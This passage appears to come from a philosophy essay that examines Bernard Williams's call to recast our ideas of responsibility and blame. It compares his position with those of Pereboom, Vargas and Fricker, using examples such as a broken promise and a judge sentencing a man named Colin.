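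Russell concedes that the pessimism will probably fade as people move away from the morality system, but he thinks some unease would be reasonable. He compares it with a sensible attitude to death, somewhere between Pascal's despair at there being no afterlife and the complete calm of the Epicureans. This seems right, since people who never believed in an afterlife can still mind dying. Similarly, Daniel's mother could be troubled that a teacher took an interest in only one of her sons even if she had never believed in a pure will.

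The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. If Russell and Williams give up basic desert, they differ from Pereboom mainly about whether anger like that of Colin's brother is justified when it can't achieve anything. This disagreement is real but much smaller than one would expect between people who believe in responsibility and people who deny it.

### What would recasting change?

Williams says we must "recast our ethical conceptions", but the lecture ends soon afterwards and he never set out the new ones in full. Some of what he wanted is clear from his other work.

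Suppose your friend breaks another promise to drive you to the airport. You can still be annoyed and tell her that she ought to have come, without wondering whether she made herself unreliable. You might also pay more attention to responses other than blame, such as disappointment or a loss of trust. Robert Wallace reports that Russell wants a theory of responsibility to cover many such responses, including thinking that someone is creepy or a cad. If your friend had failed to come because she was helping an important cause, she could say that the cause mattered more, without inventing an obligation to help it.

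The changes would be greater in your dealings with other people. You would stop telling the brutal husband that he had a reason to be kinder all along, and a judge could no longer tell Colin that his sentence had a kind of justice that didn't depend on luck.

Russell contrasts Williams's radical programme with the compatibilism of Dennett, who called his own views "only moderately revisionary". Yet most of the changes in Williams's programme are fairly moderate too. They would make people more honest about blame without greatly altering whom they blame. Punishment might have to change much more, but Williams says least about what should happen there.

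### Did he leave the task undone?

A critic might say that Williams rejected ideas about responsibility and left other people to replace them. He accepted that some of his work was destructive, though he preferred to call it "impurely negative". He didn't offer a replacement because he thought that no single conception of responsibility was correct, and that even one society needs different conceptions for different purposes.

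Fricker (2020), in *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom*, suggests a deeper explanation. She argues that Williams's ethical philosophy grows from the single conviction that what reason requires of everyone leaves much open about how to live. She calls this openness ethical freedom, which differs from free will because it concerns what reason requires of us, not what causes our choices. She traces several of his best-known views to it, including his view of internal reasons. If the husband's reasons depend on what he already cares about, reason alone can't determine how he should treat his wife.

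If Fricker is right, Williams could hardly have worked out the new ethical ideas for everyone. People would have to develop them together, starting from what they already valued.

But some people are in a much better position to do this than others. Hallvard Lillehammer (2020), replying to a lecture of Fricker's, points out that the absence of rational constraints doesn't by itself enable anyone to do anything worthwhile. Privileged or lucky people may enjoy constructing the values they live by, while others may feel only that something is missing. For example, the girl whose father won't let her go to school isn't rationally required to live as he wants, but that is little use to her without a school or anyone to take her side. This supports Williams's remark that political and social freedom is the more important question.

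Other philosophers, such as Manuel Vargas, have been more willing than Williams to design a replacement for our idea of responsibility. Vargas's *Building Better Beings* (2013) separates what people now believe about responsibility from what they ought to believe. He thinks that many people now have a libertarian idea of responsibility, and that we have too little evidence that anyone has the freedom it requires. So he recommends a revised idea that doesn't require that freedom. He justifies the practice of praise and blame on the grounds that it helps people recognise moral considerations and act on them. Like Williams, he thinks we can correct our idea of responsibility without giving it up, but he also supplies a general test for the revised idea.

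If Colin's judge asked Pereboom, Vargas and Williams about the two extra years, Pereboom would tell her to remove them. Vargas would tell her to ask whether a practice of imposing such sentences makes people better at responding to moral considerations, which she could at least investigate. Williams would probably object that Vargas makes desert depend too much on its usefulness. He would also say, reasonably, that philosophers have no special authority to decide what a society should value. But the judge still has to pass sentence, and Williams has told her only which justification she can't use.
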